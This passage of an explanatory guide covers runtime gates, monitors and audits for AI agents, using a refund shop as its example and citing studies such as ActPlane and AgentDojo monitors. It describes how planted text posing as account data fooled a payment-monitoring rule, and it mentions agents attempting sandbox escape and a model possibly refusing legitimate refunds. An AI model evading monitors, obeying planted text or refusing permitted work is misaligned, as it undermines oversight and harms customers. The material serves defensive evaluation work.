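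A cumulative limit needs extra care when it goes live because it can count usage from before it was switched on. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a company gateway on which administrators can test a draft limit against current usage. If they switch the limit on without testing it first, it counts everything used so far in the period and may block people at once. Similarly, if the shop's $200 daily cap were switched on partway through the day, it would block a customer who had already received $190 that day and was due another $20.

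Log-only results for such a cap also differ from real operation, because refunds the cap would block still go out. Suppose a customer has received $180 today, and the assistant proposes $60 and later $10. With the cap in force, the gate would block the $60 and allow the $10. In log-only mode, the shop pays the $60 and the total rises to $240, so the $10 is logged as a violation too. To avoid this, the program can keep a second total that leaves out refunds the new rule would have blocked.

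### Auditing blocked and allowed actions

The log shows how many proposals a rule would block, but not how many of those blocks would be correct. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) makes the same point about disagreements between an old policy and a new one, which are useful to investigate but don't give an error rate. A reviewer has to judge a sample of proposals. They should see the conversation and the order's records but not the gate's verdict, which could influence their judgement.

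In the example, staff could review all 189 blocked proposals. The 9,811 allowed ones are harder to audit because they contain only 10 misses. A random sample of 300 allowed proposals would include no misses about 73% of the time.

Finding no misses in that sample is also much weaker evidence than catching 300 seeded violations. It shows that fewer than about 1% of the *allowed proposals* are violations. If 1% of the 9,811 allowed proposals were violations, there would be 98 misses against 90 catches, a miss rate of 52%.

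The shop should therefore sample more heavily where misses are likely, such as damage claims and refunds just below a limit, and keep a smaller random sample of everything else. It then has to weight the results. If staff check half of the damage claims and 1% of the other refunds, each miss found in the first group counts as 2 and each miss found in the second counts as 100.

### Practising the stop and the restore

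The shop rarely uses its hard stop or its backups, so faults in them can go unnoticed for months. In a stop drill, a test program keeps sending $1 refunds to the shop's own account while an employee presses the stop button during a quiet hour, without warning the engineers. The shop measures how long payments continue after the button is pressed. If they continue for four minutes, an assistant making 20 refunds a minute, each of up to $100, could pay out up to $8,000 more. Staff then restart the assistant's program to check that refunds stay off, and the people authorised to clear the stop do so with their own logins.

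For a restore drill, staff load the latest backup into an empty account that can't reach the payment company. They should use only the written procedure and copies that the shop controls. They record how long the restore takes and how many writes are missing, add payments made after the backup from the payment company's list, and run the seeded proposals. If the customer has received $80 on order 7731 and the restored gate still allows $34, the staff have missed a step. Restoring only one table wouldn't reveal that a necessary password exists only on the old server.

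### Which check catches which error

The seeded proposals should include errors that the gate is likely to miss, so that the shop knows where it needs another safeguard.

| Type of error | Example | Schema check | Range check | Invariant check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malformed | "Sixty dollars" as text | Catches it | Not run | Not run |
| Out of range | $840 | Only if the schema includes the limit | Catches it | Catches it if it also exceeds the order's total |
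| Inconsistent with records | $60 when $34 is left | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it if the records are right |
| Plausible but false | $30 for an undamaged lamp | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it without an independent record of damage |
| Right value for the wrong person | The correct $30, but on another customer's order | Misses it | Misses it, because the order exists | Catches it if a rule compares the owner with the login |
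| Harmful content in valid form | An explanation that contains another customer's address | Misses it | Misses it | Usually misses it |
| Omitted action | No refund for a returned parcel | No proposal to check | No proposal to check | A scheduled search of the records can find it |
| Missing or wrong rule | A voucher counted as money paid | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it, or blocks valid refunds |

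The schema column has only one sure catch, in keeping with the earlier benchmarks in which valid objects often had wrong contents.

A gate that examines only an agent's final call can miss errors that depend on earlier calls. In *From Evidence to Action*, Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that should refund a duplicate charge. It looks up one charge of $49.99 and refunds another of the same amount. The refund may be correct, but the agent never checked the charge it refunded. Such a gate would allow the refund, while a rule that requires an earlier look-up of the same charge would stop it.

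Lin and colleagues also tested omissions. In 175 of their 656 cases, the agent was supposed to investigate, find that it shouldn't act, and stop. Ten combinations of models and agent programs succeeded in 34% to 73% of these cases. When the same combinations only had to judge a fixed proposal, they were right 78% to 98% of the time. An agent that gives up before investigating makes no consequential proposal, so a gate has nothing to block.

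### Rules enforced by the operating system

A gate around tool calls can't track what a program does after a tool starts it. ActPlane puts its checks in the operating system's kernel, which handles file access, network connections and program launches. One rule prevents a coding agent from committing code unless the tests have passed since the last edit. ActPlane labels programs and files and passes the labels on, so the rule still applies when the agent puts the commit command in a script and runs the script later.

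Zheng, Wu and colleagues tested ActPlane on 361 workplace and personal-assistant tasks that invited harmful actions, such as leaking passwords. Before the agent started each task, a model wrote rules based on the task's description, and the kernel then enforced them. Of the 106 tasks that ended unsafely without ActPlane, 28 still ended unsafely with it.

The remaining 28 fall into three groups, which the team doesn't count separately. In two groups, the harm was in a message or in a file's contents, neither of which ActPlane inspects. In the third, the agent changed something inside another service, such as a database, through a route that ActPlane didn't monitor.

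ActPlane also intervened in 16% of the tasks that had ended safely without it, or about 41 of 255. It stopped 78 unsafe tasks, so roughly a third of its approximately 119 interventions were unnecessary.

The 190 test sessions for coding agents give a more detailed comparison. A violation counts as handled successfully if the system detected it and the agent then complied.

| System | Successes on 114 violations | False blocks in 76 compliant sessions |
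|---|---|---|
| ActPlane | 86 | 18 |
| ActPlane without explanations | 27 | 1 |
| Pattern matching on tool calls | 38 | 28 |

ActPlane detected about as many violations without explanations as with them, but agents given only a generic error rarely corrected their behaviour. Rules that were too broad caused 17 of its 18 false blocks. The team then gave the rule-writing model evidence from the 28 failed sessions and let it revise the rules once. With the revised rules, 26 of those sessions succeeded. The team reran only those 28 sessions, so the result doesn't show how many acceptable actions the revised rules would block.

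### What a stricter gate costs

*A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of error by comparing two gates for company agents on 1,936 actions. The simpler gate checks the user's role and a list of permitted tools. The stricter one also checks, among other things, the type of data, the remaining budget, human approvals, and whether an agent has passed on more authority than it has. An action must pass every check.

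| | Simpler gate | Stricter gate |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions on 842 unsafe actions | 565 (67.1%) | 798 (94.8%) |
| Interventions on 1,094 safe actions | 23 (2.1%) | 46 (4.2%) |
| Tasks completed | 90.7% | 86.9% |
| Median delay per action | 38 ms | 71 ms |

Every agent in the comparison ran with a gate, so the drop of 3.8 percentage points in completed tasks measures the effect of switching from one gate to another. The 798 interventions include 121 requests for human approval, which prevent harm only if the person says no, and 58 instructions to save some usable work before the budget ran out. The gate blocked the action outright in the other 619 cases, or 73.5% of the unsafe actions.

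In this test, 43% of the actions were unsafe, and 95% of the stricter gate's interventions were correct. If only 100 of 10,000 proposals were violations, the same error rates would give about 95 correct interventions and 416 unnecessary ones, so fewer than one in five interventions would be correct.

Tripathi and colleagues separate two causes of misses. If c is the true situation and ĉ is the description that the gate receives, then

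> P(unsafe action allowed) ≤ P(ĉ ≠ c) + P(unsafe action allowed | ĉ = c).

The first term covers wrong facts and the second covers wrong decisions based on correct facts. The team attributes the 44 misses mainly to wrong facts, including mislabelled documents, outdated service records and missing risk tags. The refund shop would therefore need to audit its order records as well as its code. The gate did worst on attempts to escape a sandbox or reach the network, intervening in only 34 of 43 cases because its classification of commands was incomplete. The team wrote its own test cases and reports no uncertainty ranges, so these rates may not hold elsewhere.

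A gate doesn't always reduce the number of completed tasks. Sankar and colleagues found a success rate of 72.7% without their gate and 70.9% with a gate that explained its denials, a difference that could be due to chance. When the gate didn't explain its denials, success fell to 68.9%, a clearer loss. The effect of the gate with explanations varied by model, ranging from a gain of 4.4 percentage points to a loss of 6.5.

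### Monitors that fired on 29.3% of harmless runs

Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) report a much higher false-alarm rate in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, which Zheng and colleagues cite in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*. They replayed recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which planted text tries to hijack an agent. Their monitors used five general rules that required an earlier approval before any risky action, such as a payment or a deletion. The rules fired on 70.1% of 1,931 successful attacks and on 36 of 123 benign runs (29.3%).

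Much of the second figure is due to how the runs were recorded. In each AgentDojo run, the user sends one message giving the task and never has a chance to approve anything. The rules therefore fired on every action they classified as risky, and in the banking tasks they fired on 79.2% of benign runs. In τ-bench, where users do reply, Kekatos and colleagues found an approval before the change in 52.5% of 1,980 recorded conversations.

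The figure is also a share of whole runs, so it isn't comparable with the 1% of proposals in the refund example. If each run contained ten independent proposals and the gate had a 1% chance of wrongly blocking each one, it would interrupt 9.6% of runs. With only 123 benign runs, the uncertainty range for the measured figure is 22.0% to 37.8%. Kekatos and colleagues consider the general rules suitable for picking out runs for human review, not for blocking actions.

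A rule that flagged a bank transfer only if the recipient hadn't appeared in earlier account data did better than the general payment rule. It cut alarms on benign banking runs from 44% to 24%, though detection of successful attacks fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. The two alarm rates come from only 25 benign runs, but across 700 benign banking runs with various models, the more specific rule removed 75 alarms and added none.

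The team then attacked its own rule by planting a line that looked like an entry in the account data and named the attacker as a known recipient. The rule no longer flagged 94% of the runs it had flagged before. A corrected version trusted a recipient only if the name came from the result of a look-up the agent had made, and the planted line no longer worked. Both versions had the same error rates on the original recordings, so a test without an attacker would not have revealed the weakness.

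Kekatos and colleagues also found two faults in their own checks. One was a search for the letters "ack", as in "acknowledge", which also matched unrelated tools for the messaging service Slack. The corrections raised detection from 61.6% to 70.1% and lowered the false-alarm rate from 31.7% to 29.3%.

### How rules age

A correct rule can become wrong even if its code doesn't change. Of the shop's 10,000 past refunds, 40 were above its $100 limit. If another 70 were between $91 and $100 and the shop raises its prices by 10%, 110 similar refunds will exceed the limit, almost three times as many as before.

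Changes to tools can have the same effect. A new payment program may rename a field or take amounts in cents instead of dollars. In a survey of 64 software projects, Zheng, Wu and colleagues found that 64% of the written rules that software could check depended on details of the project, such as which command runs the tests. When a project replaces that command, somebody has to update the rule.

A new model may make different mistakes. *Benchmarking LLM-Guided Control-Plane Policies for Backend Fault Isolation in HAProxy* (2026) tested models that direct web traffic away from faulty servers. Fixed limits intervened in 1.63% of steps overall, ranging from zero to 5.2% by model. The models that never triggered a limit included two with perfect results and a tiny one that did almost nothing. If blocks become rarer after the shop changes its model, the new model may be better, it may be refusing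 to make refunds, or it may be making errors that the rules don't cover.

The shop should rerun its tests after any change to prices, tools, the model or the returns policy. It should also review all the rules at least once a year, as the SEC requires of brokers. The person responsible for the returns policy should decide what each rule means, and the engineer who maintains the payment program should check the code and its data sources. Someone from customer service should also take part, since customers complain about false blocks but rarely about receiving too much money. A model can draft a rule change, but it shouldn't be able to put it into effect. Loosening a limit should require a second person's approval.

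Every miss that the shop finds should become a permanent test. Tripathi and colleagues write this as

> Sₜ₊₁ = Sₜ ∪ Fₜ,

where Sₜ is the current set of tests and Fₜ the newly found failures. They update the policy in the same way, by adding new or stricter rules after each failure. But if rules only ever accumulate or tighten, the gate can't correct its false blocks. The shop should therefore store wrongly blocked refunds as tests as well, and relax or remove the rules that blocked them.

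A rule that hasn't blocked anything for a year may still be needed. The current model may never try to refund more than the $84 on order 7731, but the next one might. A seeded refund of $34.01 will show whether the rule still works.
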